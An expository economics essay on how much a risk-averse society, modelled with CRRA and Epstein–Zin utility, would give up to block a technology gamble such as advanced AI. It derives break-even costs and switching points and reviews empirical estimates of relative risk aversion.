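# Would a risk-averse society pay to block a technology that might bring catastrophe?

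## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Economists have a standard method for estimating how much a society should give up to avoid a danger to its whole standard of living. They have applied it to depressions, pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, and more recently to technologies, especially advanced artificial intelligence, that could make everyone much richer but could also impoverish or kill people.

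The society can either accept the technology or block it. If it accepts, its consumption is multiplied by an uncertain factor X, called the technology gamble. X is 3 if the technology triples consumption and 0.5 if it halves it. Blocking means preventing the technology permanently and everywhere. The society then stays on its present path, but loses a share κ of its consumption every year from then on, called the blocking cost. This cost covers whatever the ban itself uses up or destroys, such as inspectors' labour and the harmless products that disappear along with the dangerous ones. It excludes the gains the technology would have brought, because X already includes them. With a blocking cost of 10%, a household that consumes $50,000 a year would live on $45,000.

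The break-even cost, κ*, is the highest cost the society would accept to block the technology. If κ* is 15%, the society would accept a ban that costs 10% but not one that costs 20%. κ* can also be negative, in which case the society would reject even a free ban and would pay to have the technology.

### One household and its utility

These calculations treat society as a representative agent, a single household whose choices stand for everyone's. A country of ten million households that together consume $500 billion a year becomes one household consuming $50,000. This makes the mathematics manageable but hides how consumption is distributed. If consumption rose to $90,000 in half the households and fell to $10,000 in the other half, the average would still be $50,000 and the result would not change. Pindyck and Wang (2009) acknowledge in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*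 that their model amounts to an economy of identical households and ignores the differences between real ones.

The household ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, an even chance of $100,000 or $25,000 is as good as a certain $50,000, although the average of the two amounts is $62,500. The $12,500 gap comes from aversion to risk.

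Most of this literature uses a utility function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ equals 1. Relative risk aversion, γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of a further dollar by 2^γ, which is 2 when γ is 1, 4 when γ is 2 and 16 when γ is 4. "Constant" means that a household judges a given percentage gamble the same way however rich it is. If it turns down an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 25% when it consumes $20,000 a year, it also turns that gamble down at $200,000.

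A deadweight cost is a loss that nobody receives. Suppose the state takes $100 from one person, gives $90 to another, and uses up $10 worth of labour to do it. The $90 is a transfer and the $10 is the deadweight cost. Transfers cancel out when one household stands for everybody, so the blocking cost κ should contain only deadweight costs. If a ban only moved profits from one industry to another, κ would be zero.

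### How the shape of utility changes with γ

The choice of γ hardly matters for small risks. To avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1% of consumption, a household with γ = 2 would give up about 0.01% of its consumption, and a household with γ = 4 about 0.02%. At consumption levels far from the present one, the utility functions differ in kind as well as degree. Present consumption equals 1 in the table and the examples below it.

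| γ | Utility | As consumption grows without limit | As consumption falls towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (example: 0.5) | 2√c | Utility rises without limit | Utility falls to a floor of 0 |
| 1 | log c | Utility rises without limit | Utility falls without limit |
| Above 1 (example: 2) | −1/c | Utility approaches a ceiling of 0 | Utility falls without limit |

At γ = 0.5, the household has a utility of 2 today and would have 0 if it lost everything. Quadrupling its consumption would raise its utility by 2, as much as losing everything would lower it. The household is therefore indifferent to a bet with even odds of quadrupling its consumption or losing all of it, and would take the bet for any larger prize.

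Under logarithmic utility, doubling consumption raises utility by as much as halving it lowers utility, and a thousandfold gain likewise offsets a thousandfold loss. But no finite gain can offset any chance, however small, of consumption falling to zero.

With γ = 2, utility today is −1 and can never rise above 0. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise utility by at most 1 unit, and halving consumption would lower it by 1 unit. With γ = 3, a fall in consumption of only 29% would offset the gain from unlimited wealth.

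These floors and ceilings are harmless when the stakes are modest, but when gains and losses are both huge, they can determine the answer before anyone has estimated a probability. At γ = 2, raising the possible gain from tenfold to a thousandfold increases its value only from 0.9 units to 0.999, while raising the possible loss from 90% of consumption to 99% increases the harm from 9 units to 99. At γ = 0.5, the same change in the gain increases its value from about 4 units to about 61, while the larger loss increases the harm only from 1.4 units to 1.8. The choice of γ therefore determines whether the size of the gain or the size of the loss needs the more careful estimate.

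Work on catastrophes usually sets γ above 1. Martin and Pindyck (2015) do so in most of *Averting Catastrophes*, and cite a range of 2 to 5 or higher in finance and macroeconomics. With γ above 1, expected utility is finite only if near-total losses are sufficiently rare, so they have to assume that these losses are.

### Why economists use a permanent share of consumption

Units of utility have meaning only within the function that produced them, and they can't be used as payment. Economists therefore convert the harm from a danger into the percentage cut in consumption, now and in every later year, that would leave the household exactly as well off as the danger would.

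Martin and Pindyck give an example of a household with γ = 2 that consumes 1 today and 1 at a later date, and faces a catastrophe that will certainly halve the later amount. If the household does nothing, its utility is −(1 + 2) = −3. If it gives up a share w of consumption at both dates to avert the catastrophe, its utility is −2/(1−w). The two are equal when w is one third. The household would therefore give up as much as a third of its total consumption to avert a catastrophe that destroys only a quarter of it, because the loss would come when the household is poor and each unit of consumption matters more to its utility.

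Another advantage of the measure is that it puts benefits and costs in the same unit. Martin and Pindyck distinguish willingness to pay, which is the most a society would sacrifice, from the cost, which is the permanent consumption tax that would raise the money needed. If there is only one catastrophe to consider, the society should avert it when its willingness to pay exceeds the cost. The comparison between κ* and κ has the same form.

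CRRA utility suits this treatment because the household's answer does not depend on how rich it is and, under Martin and Pindyck's assumptions, stays the same over time. In Pindyck and Wang's model, a permanent tax on consumption costs households only the revenue it raises, whereas most taxes also destroy some value by changing behaviour. The consumption tax lowers consumption by the same fraction in every year and every possible state of the economy, so households have no reason to save or invest differently.

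Ordinary project appraisal takes interest rates and prices as given. This is reasonable for a bridge, but not for removing the risk of catastrophe, which changes the whole economy, including the interest rate used in the appraisal. In the January 2011 revision of Pindyck and Wang's paper, the risk-free interest rate rises from 0.8% to 8.6% once households no longer need to save against disaster.

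The convention assumes that a cost permanently lowers the level of consumption but leaves its growth rate unchanged. A referee suggested that Martin and Pindyck instead measure both benefits and costs as reductions in growth, but they thought this much less reasonable for costs and kept to levels. The assumption fits a technology ban less well, because a ban that slowed research in general would cost a little at first and more each decade. A constant κ can represent that rising cost only as an equivalent permanent share.

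### From business cycles to catastrophes

The economist Robert Lucas introduced the measure in 1987 to ask what households would pay to eliminate the economy's ordinary ups and downs. His answer was less than 0.01% of consumption. It is so small because the cost is roughly half of γ times the variance of consumption around its trend. If consumption typically strays 3% from trend and γ is 1, the cost is 0.045%. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Lucas (2003) concluded that the important remaining gains would come from better incentives to work and save, and that finer control of spending would add little. The address put the cost of business cycles at 0.05% of consumption, a figure that *Are the Costs of the Business Cycle “Trivially Small”?* disputes on the ground that people differ in their attitudes to risk.

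Lucas's figure is small because he left out rare economic collapses. Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, included them and found that society would give up around 20% of GDP each year to eliminate them. He took the odds from his earlier record of 35 countries over a century, in which output fell by 15% or more in just under 2% of years. Even recessions look costlier when the analysis allows for lopsided losses. *Disasters Everywhere*, which treats every downturn in advanced economies since 1870 as a possible "mini-disaster", puts the cost at about 15% of consumption in simulations that assume low risk aversion.

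Historical records contain little evidence about dangers without precedent, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Pindyck and Wang therefore inferred the odds from the behaviour of the American economy between 1947 and 2008. Investors demanded a return on shares about 6.6 percentage points above the safe interest rate, and the two economists calculated what perceived risk of catastrophe would explain both that premium and the observed levels of investment, growth and interest rates. In the 2011 revision, with γ = 2, they estimated a 1.5% annual chance of a shock that would destroy, on average, about 30% of the capital stock, which here includes people's skills as well as machines and buildings. Society would accept a permanent consumption tax of about 15% to remove this risk.

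That result looks robust, because doubling γ to 4 raises the tax only to 17.6%. The tax changes little because the model is fitted to the premium on shares. If households are more risk-averse, smaller catastrophes are enough to explain that premium, and the expected loss drops from 30% to 17%. An analyst who sets the odds for a new technology by judgement has no such offset, so a change in γ has its full effect on the answer.

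Estimates of how bad a catastrophe is likely to be also vary widely with the method, even when the model, country and period are the same. In their October 2012 revision, Pindyck and Wang identified shocks from the month-to-month pattern of stock returns and found small, frequent ones, about one every 1.4 years with a mean loss of 4%. These estimates imply about a 5% chance of at least one loss of 25% or more within fifty years, compared with about 32% under the 2011 parameters. The revision also evaluates a different policy, a cap on losses at 15% of the capital stock, and finds that a tax of about 7% would be worth paying for it.

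### A technology also brings gains

Jones (2024, 2025), Growiec and Prettner (2025) and Chen (2026) extended this work to advanced AI. Barro, like Pindyck and Wang, considers how much a household would pay to remove a pure loss, and the household would always pay something. But blocking a technology also means giving up its benefits, so a household might not pay anything to block it.

In a short extension on "bonanzas," Martin and Pindyck use the same equations to calculate what society would pay for projects, such as speculative basic research, that raise the chance of an upward jump in consumption. A technology gamble combines a possible upward jump with a possible catastrophe, and the household must accept or reject both together.

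Suppose a technology is equally likely to double or halve consumption permanently. With γ = 2, the household finds this as bad as a certain, permanent cut of 20%, so its break-even cost is 20%. With γ = 1, the doubling and the halving cancel out, and the break-even cost is zero. With γ = 0.5, the break-even cost is −12.5%, so the household would agree to a block only if it came with a permanent 12.5% increase in consumption.

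## Calculating the most a society would pay

The simplest case is a technology that arrives today. Everyone learns immediately whether it has succeeded or failed, and it multiplies consumption by the same factor X in every later year. A short calculation then gives the break-even cost.

### A gamble settled today

Let c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on be the household's yearly consumption on its present path. The household counts utility in year t at β^t of its full value, where β is a yearly discount factor slightly below 1. With β = 0.96, a unit of utility next year counts for as much as 0.96 units today. Lifetime utility on the present path is

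U = the sum over all years of β^t · c_t^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

If the household accepts the technology, each c_t becomes X·c_t. Raising a product to a power raises each part to that power, so every year's utility is multiplied by X^(1−γ), and expected lifetime utility is E[X^(1−γ)]·U, where E denotes the average over outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the household blocks the technology, each c_t becomes (1−κ)·c_t and lifetime utility is (1−κ)^(1−γ)·U. At the break-even cost the two are equal, and U cancels:

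(1−κ*)^(1−γ) = E[X^(1−γ)]

κ* = 1 − (E[X^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

The quantity subtracted from 1 is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed multiple of consumption that the household finds as good as the gamble. For an even chance of doubling or halving consumption, it is 0.8 at γ = 2, so the break-even cost is 1 − 0.8, or the 20% given earlier.

The discount factor and the economy's normal growth affect only U, so they cancel as long as U is finite. They affect only U because the gamble and the cost of the block start on the same day, and each multiplies consumption in every later year by a constant factor. A patient household and an impatient one with the same γ would therefore pay the same share. The discount factor also cancels in Lucas's calculation for business cycles, because his shocks have the same distribution every year.

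When γ is 1, the exponent 1/(1−γ) is undefined, and logarithmic utility gives 1 − κ* = exp(E[log X]). This is the limit of the general formula as γ approaches 1. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), a paper on how noisy choices relate to risk preferences, restricts CRRA utility to gambles whose outcomes all stay above some positive minimum. The formula needs a similar restriction when γ is 1 or more, because otherwise the expected loss of utility can be infinite.

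### From the average outcome to the worst one

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of multiplying consumption by 10 and a 10% chance of dividing it by 10. This example is invented, and its figures are calculated from the formula.

| γ | Certainty equivalent is the | Value | Break-even cost κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | 9.01 | −801% |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 6.31 | −531% |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 0.917 | 8.3% |
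| 3 | Power mean of order −2 | 0.316 | 68.4% |
| 4 | Power mean of order −3 | 0.215 | 78.5% |
| 10 | Power mean of order −9 | 0.129 | 87.1% |
| Without limit | Worst outcome | 0.1 | 90% |

All of these are averages of the same two outcomes. At γ = 0 the household cares only about expected consumption, so its average is the arithmetic mean, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.01. At γ = 1 it cares about proportional changes, so its average is the geometric mean, 10^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 6.31. Both households strongly favor the technology, and the one at γ = 1 would agree to a block only if its consumption rose more than sixfold in exchange.

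At γ = 2, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the outcomes and then inverts the result. The reciprocals of 10 and 0.1 are 0.1 and 10, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09, and the harmonic mean is 1/1.09, or about 0.917. The likely gain contributes only 0.09 of the 1.09, and the unlikely loss contributes the rest. At γ = 3, the formula averages squared reciprocals, and the gain contributes 0.009 while the loss contributes 10, so the size of the gain has almost no influence on the result.

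For any gamble of this kind, κ* rises with γ. A household with γ = 2 has utility −1/c, and one with γ = 3 has utility −1/(2c²). The second utility is minus half the square of the first, which makes it a concave function of the first, so the more cautious household dislikes any uncertainty about the other's utility. When the γ = 2 household is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 0.917, the γ = 3 household strictly prefers the sure amount and would accept a smaller one. The same argument works for any two values of γ.

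Also, κ* can't exceed the worst possible loss, which is 90% here, because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. A household that gave up more than 90% to block the technology would be worse off than if it had allowed the technology and the worst had happened.

When the worst outcome is the loss of everything, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit the answer. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which studies how language models play a game about a shared risk, includes such a case. A player with 40 units of money can pay 20 and keep the other 20 for certain, or pay nothing and lose all 40 with probability p. The player prefers to pay if γ is at least 1 − log₂(1/(1−p)), which is 0.85 when p is 10%. The break-even formula gives the same threshold. By that formula, the largest share of the money the player would give up to remove a 10% risk of losing everything rises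 from 10% at γ = 0 to 19% at γ = 0.5 and 50% at γ = 0.85. When γ is 1 or more, the player would give up any share short of the whole.

Real technologies have more than two possible outcomes. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) study when an animal, a person or a program should collect a reward that is still growing. If the reward grows at an average rate g with random variation of size σ, risk aversion lowers the growth rate used in the decision to g − γσ²/2. Similarly, for a technology gamble in which X has mean m and the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the certainty equivalent is m·e^(−γs²/2). For a technology that doubles consumption on average, with s = 1, κ* is −21% at γ = 1, 26% at γ = 2 and 55% at γ = 3. When m = 1 and s is small, κ* is close to γs²/2, which is Lucas's approximation.

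Lucas measures the percentage by which the risky path would have to rise to be as good as the safe one, whereas κ* is a percentage cut in the safe path. The two percentages are almost identical for ordinary recessions but differ widely when the stakes are large. In the tenfold example at γ = 3, the household would give up to 68% of its consumption to block the technology, but it would need a 216% increase in both outcomes to accept it. Both percentages come from the same preferences, so anyone comparing published figures needs to know which path the percentage applies to.

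### The switching point

Between γ = 1 and γ = 2, the household in the example goes from wanting the technology to paying for a block. To find where this happens, consider any technology that multiplies consumption by k if it succeeds and divides it by k if it fails, with probability π of failure. In units of utility,

- success adds (1 − k^(1−γ))/(γ−1);
- failure subtracts (k^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1).

Dividing the second expression by the first gives k^(γ−1). Failure therefore hurts k^(γ−1) times as much as success helps, and the household is indifferent when the odds of success are exactly that high:

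(1−π)/π = k^(γ−1)

γ = 1 + ln((1−π)/π)/ln k

With k = 10, the switching point is 1.95 if the failure probability is 10% and 3.0 if it is 1%. The table shows more cases, also calculated directly.

| Failure probability | Doubling or halving | ×10 or ÷10 | ×100 or ÷100 | ×1,000 or ÷1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.17 | 1.95 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 7.63 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 10.96 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

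As k rises along each row, the switching point falls, even though success multiplies consumption by k and failure divides it by the same factor. At γ = 2, failure hurts ten times as much as success helps when k is 10, and a hundred times as much when k is 100. A household with γ = 2 would therefore accept a 1% risk of failure when k is 10 but be almost exactly indifferent when k is 100. As k increases, the switching point approaches 1, so a household with any γ above 1 will reject a large enough gamble of this form. The switching point falls only if success is more likely than failure, because with even odds it is 1 whatever the stakes.

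The same equation gives the highest risk of failure that a household would tolerate, 1/(1 + k^(γ−1)). For tenfold stakes this is 9.1% at γ = 2, about 1% at γ = 3 and about 0.1% at γ = 4. In the running example, the 10% risk is just over the limit for γ = 2, so that household would pay only 8.3%. The amount rises steeply with γ, to 54% at γ = 2.5.

The size of the loss affects the switching point far more than the size of the gain. If success brought unlimited wealth instead of a tenfold gain, and failure still divided consumption by 10 with probability 10%, the switching point would rise only from 1.95 to 2. If success stayed at tenfold but failure only halved consumption, it would rise to 4.3. An optimist trying to persuade a cautious society to accept the technology would therefore achieve much more by showing that failure would be milder than by arguing that the benefits are larger than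 people think. Which value of γ is realistic depends on how cautious real societies are, which is an empirical question.

### A technology that may arrive in any year

Most technologies under discussion don't exist yet. Suppose that, starting next year, the technology has probability p of arriving each year until it does. Consumption grows at its normal rate g until the technology arrives, which multiplies consumption once by X from that year on. Society would have to start blocking the technology now, before anyone knows when it would have arrived.

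Let M = E[X^(1−γ)] be the factor by which the technology multiplies expected utility once it arrives. Let B = β(1+g)^(1−γ) be the weight of next year's utility relative to this year's on the normal path, after discounting and growth. The calculation assumes that B is below 1.

1. On the normal path, the whole future is worth 1 + B + B² + … = 1/(1−B) times this year's utility. With a block it is worth (1−κ)^(1−γ)/(1−B) times as much as this year's utility before the cost.
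2. Let A be the corresponding value if the household leaves the technology unblocked. This year contributes 1. Next year the technology either hasn't arrived, and the household faces the same prospects again, or it has, and the future is worth M times its normal value. Therefore A = 1 + B·[(1−p)·A + p·M/(1−B)].
3. Collecting the terms in A gives A·(1 − B + Bp) = 1 + BpM/(1−B).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1−B) and dividing by (1 − B + Bp) gives A·(1−B) = (1 − B + BpM)/(1 − B + Bp).
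5. At the break-even cost, A equals (1−κ*)^(1−γ)/(1−B), so

(1−κ*)^(1−γ) = 1 − w + wM, where w = Bp/(1 − B + Bp).

For γ = 1, B is simply β and the result is log(1−κ*) = w·E[log X].

The weight w is the expected share of the future, as the household values it today, that comes after the technology arrives. It is not the probability that the technology ever arrives, which is 100% for any p above zero. The household behaves as if it faced a gamble settled today, in which the technology arrives with probability w and otherwise nothing changes.

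With p = 1%, the average wait is 100 years. The next table, also calculated directly, applies this to the technology that multiplies or divides consumption by 10, with β = 0.96 and normal growth of 2%.

| γ | Weight w | κ* if settled today | κ* if it arrives with a 1% chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | −531% | −43% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 68.4% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% |

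The delay brings every figure closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. The right-hand side of the formula is above 1 exactly when M is, whatever the value of w, so the switching point is still 1.95. Whether the household would want a free block depends only on γ and the gamble. If the block costs, say, 5% of consumption, the decision also depends on how soon the technology is likely to come.

Discounting matters now because the household starts paying for the block today, while the danger comes later. At γ = 3, κ* is 19.5% with β = 0.90, 28.6% with β = 0.96 and 36.5% with β = 0.99. When γ is above 1, normal growth also lowers κ*, because the household will be richer when the technology arrives and gives less weight to a proportional loss then. At γ = 3 and β = 0.96, κ* would be 39.6% without normal growth, rather than 28.6%.

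Growth also creates an exception to the rule that κ* rises with γ. Take a technology that is certain to cut consumption by 20% whenever it arrives, again with p = 1%. The break-even cost falls from 6.4% at γ = 0 to 2.6% at γ = 4. Because the size of the loss is certain, caution about it doesn't lead the household to pay more, and a higher γ reduces the weight the household gives to a richer future. Martin and Pindyck point out the same ambiguity for catastrophes that can happen only once. A higher γ lowers the value of protecting future consumption when the economy is growing, but makes the household more sensitive to uncertainty about that consumption.

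Their formula for such catastrophes is the continuous-time version of the one above, with λ/(λ+ρ) in place of w. Here λ is the arrival rate, and ρ combines impatience with the effect of growth. With γ = 2, society would pay up to 14.3% of consumption to avert a catastrophe that comes once in fifty years on average and destroys an average of a quarter of consumption. A few figures in the 2014 working paper don't fit its equation. For a catastrophe expected within twenty years that destroys a third of consumption, the paper gives 22%, but the equation gives 36%.

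The assumption that the technology strikes only once greatly lowers willingness to pay. For Martin and Pindyck's catastrophe with an average wait of fifty years, willingness to pay is 14.3% if it can happen only once and 25% if it can recur. If the average wait is twenty-five years, the figures are 20% and 50%. Assuming a single event seems natural for an invention that permanently changes the economy, but a technology that keeps producing new shocks is closer to the recurring case.

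*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies the yearly version to advanced AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, and AI agents generated most of the rest. In the numerical example, there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden jump in AI productivity. The jump multiplies the household's consumption by 2.14 with probability 70% and lowers it by a quarter with probability 30%. With γ = 10, the household chooses a block that costs 1% of consumption for ever. Chen concedes in the preface that the general proposition behind the example is correct only without extinction risk, so the following check leaves out the example's 5% chance of extinction.

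The formula gives the same choice, but by a narrow margin. With Chen's β of 0.96 and growth of 2%, κ* is about 1.2%, so a block that cost 1.5% would be too expensive. The result also requires γ to be above the switching point, which is about 5.1 for this gamble. With γ = 4, which Chen uses for the share-price calculations in the same paper, κ* is −0.6%, so the household would refuse even a free block.

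### When the technology changes growth

So far, the technology has permanently raised or lowered consumption by a single factor, but it might instead change how fast consumption grows. If growth falls from 2% to 1%, consumption is 9% below its normal path after ten years and 39% below after fifty. Because the loss grows over time, no single X describes it, and the most the household would pay depends on how much weight it gives to each year.

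Suppose the growth rate changes today and stays at its new value. The future is then worth 1/(1−B′) times this year's utility, where B′ is B calculated with the new growth rate. The break-even condition becomes

(1−κ*)^(1−γ) = E[(1−B)/(1−B′)],

and β no longer cancels, even though the gamble is settled today. To prevent a certain fall in growth from 2% to 1%, a household with γ = 2 would give up 15.8% of consumption if β is 0.96 and 32.7% if β is 0.99.

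This distinction can greatly change estimates of how much business cycles reduce welfare. *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* argues that fluctuations also slow growth, and its estimates of the welfare effects are about 100 times Lucas's original ones.

When the gamble is over growth rates, discounting can reverse the decision. Consider a household with γ = 3 and a technology that raises growth from 2% to 4% with probability 90% and ends growth altogether with probability 10%. By direct calculation, with β = 0.96 the household would not block the technology even for free, and would agree to block it only if its consumption rose by 11%. With β = 0.99 it is almost exactly indifferent, and with β = 0.995 it would give up 14% of its consumption to block the technology. The gap between success and failure widens every year, and a more patient household (one with a higher β) gives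 more weight to the distant years, when the stakes are largest. Larger stakes lead a household with γ above 1 to reject gambles that it would accept on a smaller scale.

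## Choosing the degree of risk aversion

At γ = 1, the household welcomes the technology that multiplies or divides consumption by 10. At γ = 3, it would give up two thirds of its consumption to block it. Published estimates of γ run from below 1 to above 20, so an analyst could find support for either decision. The estimates differ so much partly because economists infer γ from different kinds of behaviour, such as working, saving and buying shares, which CRRA utility treats as expressions of one preference.

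### One number with three jobs

The same γ measures aversion to risk, to inequality between people, and to uneven consumption over time. If γ = 2, a household with an even chance of consuming $100,000 or $25,000 would accept a certain $40,000 instead. A government that adds up the utilities of two such households would consider $40,000 for each as good as $100,000 for one and $25,000 for the other. A household due to consume $100,000 this year and $25,000 next year would accept $40,000 in both years instead, if it doesn't discount the future. If γ = 3, the $40,000 falls to about $34,300 in all three cases.

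In the third role, economists usually use the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. If ψ is 0.5, a 1% rise in the return on saving leads a household to raise next year's consumption by 0.5% relative to this year's. Under CRRA utility, ψ equals 1/γ.

Surveys suggest that attitudes to risk, inequality and time are separate. Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, measured risk tolerance and ψ in a survey of older Americans and found essentially no correlation between them. If CRRA utility described these people, the two numbers would be identical for each person. Careless answers may have weakened the correlation, but they probably wouldn't have hidden such a close relationship. Atkinson and colleagues (2009) asked a convenience sample about all three attitudes, and the median answers implied a γ of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality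 and 8.8 for time.

### Which attitude the decision depends on

Epstein–Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, keep γ for risk and give time its own parameter, ψ. The household's welfare in year t, V_t, comes from two steps:

1. The household reduces next year's uncertain welfare to a certainty equivalent, using γ: Q_t = (E[V_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).
2. It combines this year's consumption with that amount, using ψ: V_t = [(1−β)·c_t^(1−1/ψ) + β·Q_t^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

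If ψ happens to equal 1/γ, these preferences rank prospects exactly as CRRA utility does.

For a gamble settled today, ψ has no effect on the break-even cost. Multiplying consumption by X in every year multiplies V by X, so accepting the technology is worth V·(E[X^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)) and blocking it is worth (1−κ)·V. Setting the two equal cancels V and leaves the formula already derived, except that γ now measures only risk aversion. Evidence about saving or inequality is therefore relevant to this decision only if people treat risk the same way.

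If the technology may arrive in any year, both parameters matter. The table gives κ*, calculated using the two steps above, for the tenfold gamble with a 1% chance of arrival each year, β = 0.96 and normal growth of 2%.

| ψ | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1% | 29% | 52% |
| 1 | 2% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 35% | 53% |

Moving ψ from 1/3 to 1.5 changes the answer by at most 6 percentage points, while moving γ from 2 to 4 changes it by about 50 points. ψ matters more when the technology changes the growth rate. In that case, ψ and β determine how large a loss a permanent slowdown causes, and γ determines how strongly the household wants to avoid the risk of one.

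Extinction raises a further problem, which Epstein–Zin preferences don't solve. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures with and without advanced AI using ordinary CRRA utility. They note that this makes a typical person's willingness to shift consumption over time also determine humanity's willingness to accept existential risk. They see no obvious reason why the two should be related, call the area uncharted territory, and advise treating their own results with caution. Separating γ from ψ would at least base the calculation on attitudes to risk. But economists estimate γ from gambles over income, and a person's refusal of a risky job doesn't show how much wealth would compensate for a risk to everyone's survival.

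### What the estimates measure

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how people's working hours respond to higher wages. When wages rise by 1%, an extra hour of work pays 1% more. If the worker has no other income, they also become 1% richer, so each extra dollar is worth γ% less to them. If γ is above 1, the second effect is larger and they choose shorter hours. For a worker with other income, a 1% wage rise increases total income by less than 1%, so the threshold is higher. In the United States, income from capital is about half of income from labour, so if hours stay the same as wages rise, γ is about 1.5.

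Chetty calculated a mean γ of 0.71 from 33 published sets of estimates, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. A high γ could still fit with steady hours if people valued consumption more when they worked more. Chetty used evidence on how much people cut their spending after losing a job, becoming disabled or retiring to limit the size of this effect. Allowing for it raised the mean only to 0.97. γ could be much higher than 2 only if higher wages shortened hours more sharply than any of the 33 sets of estimates implies.

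This method's weakness is that nobody in the data is choosing between risks. It measures how fast the value of extra money declines as people get richer, then uses expected utility theory to infer their risk aversion. Chetty notes that this inference also holds under a family of preferences that includes Epstein–Zin, provided the gamble resolves immediately. But he adds that people who buy insurance or shares behave as if γ were much higher, and concludes that something other than the declining value of money must explain most of their caution.

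Barsky and colleagues asked people directly to imagine choosing between a job that guaranteed their present income for life and one with an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. Someone indifferent between the two has a γ of 2. Those who took the risky job then considered a cut of one half, where indifference means a γ of 1, and those who refused it considered a cut of 20%, where indifference means a γ of 3.76. Most refused the risky job both times, which puts their γ above 3.76. This method comes closest to the technology gamble because the changes in income are large and permanent. However, the choices were hypothetical, and some people may have refused because they disliked the idea of leaving a job they already had.

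Share prices reflect choices with real money. Shares tend to fall when consumption does, so households hold them only if they pay more than safe assets. The extra return is roughly γ times the covariance between consumption growth and share returns. Suppose consumption growth typically varies by 2 percentage points a year and share returns by 17, and the two move perfectly together. An extra return of 6.6 points then requires a γ of about 19. They actually move together only loosely, so γ would have to be even higher. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott regarded 10 as the highest reasonable value, and economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle, after their 1985 paper.

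Pindyck and Wang could explain the same premium with a γ of only 2 or 4 by assuming that investors also fear rare catastrophes. An analyst therefore can't infer γ from share prices without first specifying the odds of disaster. Taking a γ of 10 or 20 from a model without disasters, and then adding a catastrophic technology, counts the fear of catastrophe twice.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) is the largest review of the evidence. It collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that relate consumption growth to asset returns, and includes only studies that separate γ from ψ. The 2022 working paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, gives a median estimate of 1.26 for studies in economics journals and 17.82 for those in finance journals.

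Elminejad and colleagues argue that both literatures exaggerate γ, because researchers and editors tend to discard estimates that are negative or statistically insignificant. An imprecise study then gets published only if its estimate happens to be large. After several statistical corrections for this, the mean falls to about 1 in economics and to between 2 and 7 in finance. The finance range is wide because the correction methods give different results. Studies of shareholders also find lower values than studies of whole populations. These data are limited in that most of the consumption changes they contain are a few per cent a year.

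The values researchers assume are largely unrelated to these results. Among 446 assumed values in 200 other studies, the most common was 10, and many of the studies simply cited Mehra and Prescott. Chen also uses 10 in the example where blocking the technology is worth paying for.

Governments choose a similar number when they decide how much weight to give future benefits. The usual formula, the Ramsey rule, sets the interest rate for judging public projects equal to a rate of impatience plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. Britain's Treasury has used a γ of 1, while advisers to the French government recommended 2. With growth of 2% a year, using 2 instead of 1 raises the interest rate by two percentage points. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts, whose preferred values of γ had a mean of about 1.3 and a median of 1. Most of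 these experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended an interest rate, so γ was only one factor in their judgement. Their γ also reflects a view about fairness between generations, so it does not directly apply to a gamble settled today.

Income taxes give another estimate of attitudes to inequality. If a government wants every taxpayer to lose the same amount of utility, γ equals ln(1 − marginal rate)/ln(1 − average rate). For a person who pays 20% of income in tax and 30% on the last pound earned, γ is 1.6, and British tax schedules imply about 1.5. *The marginal utility of income* compares the reported happiness of people with different incomes, using six surveys that cover over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Its estimates range from 1.19 to 1.34. They depend on the assumption that a step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale means as much as a step from 8 to 9. Correcting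 for one possible bias of this kind lowers the combined estimate only from 1.26 to 1.24.

### The arguments for low and high values

Economists who favour values near 1 point out that wages in rich countries have risen many times over without people giving up most of their work. In a simple labour-supply model, people have no income besides their wages, and a 1% rise in wages would lengthen hours by 0.5% if it didn't make them richer. A tenfold rise in wages then leaves hours unchanged at γ = 1, but shortens them by 44% at γ = 2 and by 60% at γ = 3. Chetty treats the decline in hours over the past century as the evidence least favourable to a low γ, and even that raises his estimate only to about 2. He thinks anyone who proposes a higher value has to explain why people keep working so much as they get richer.

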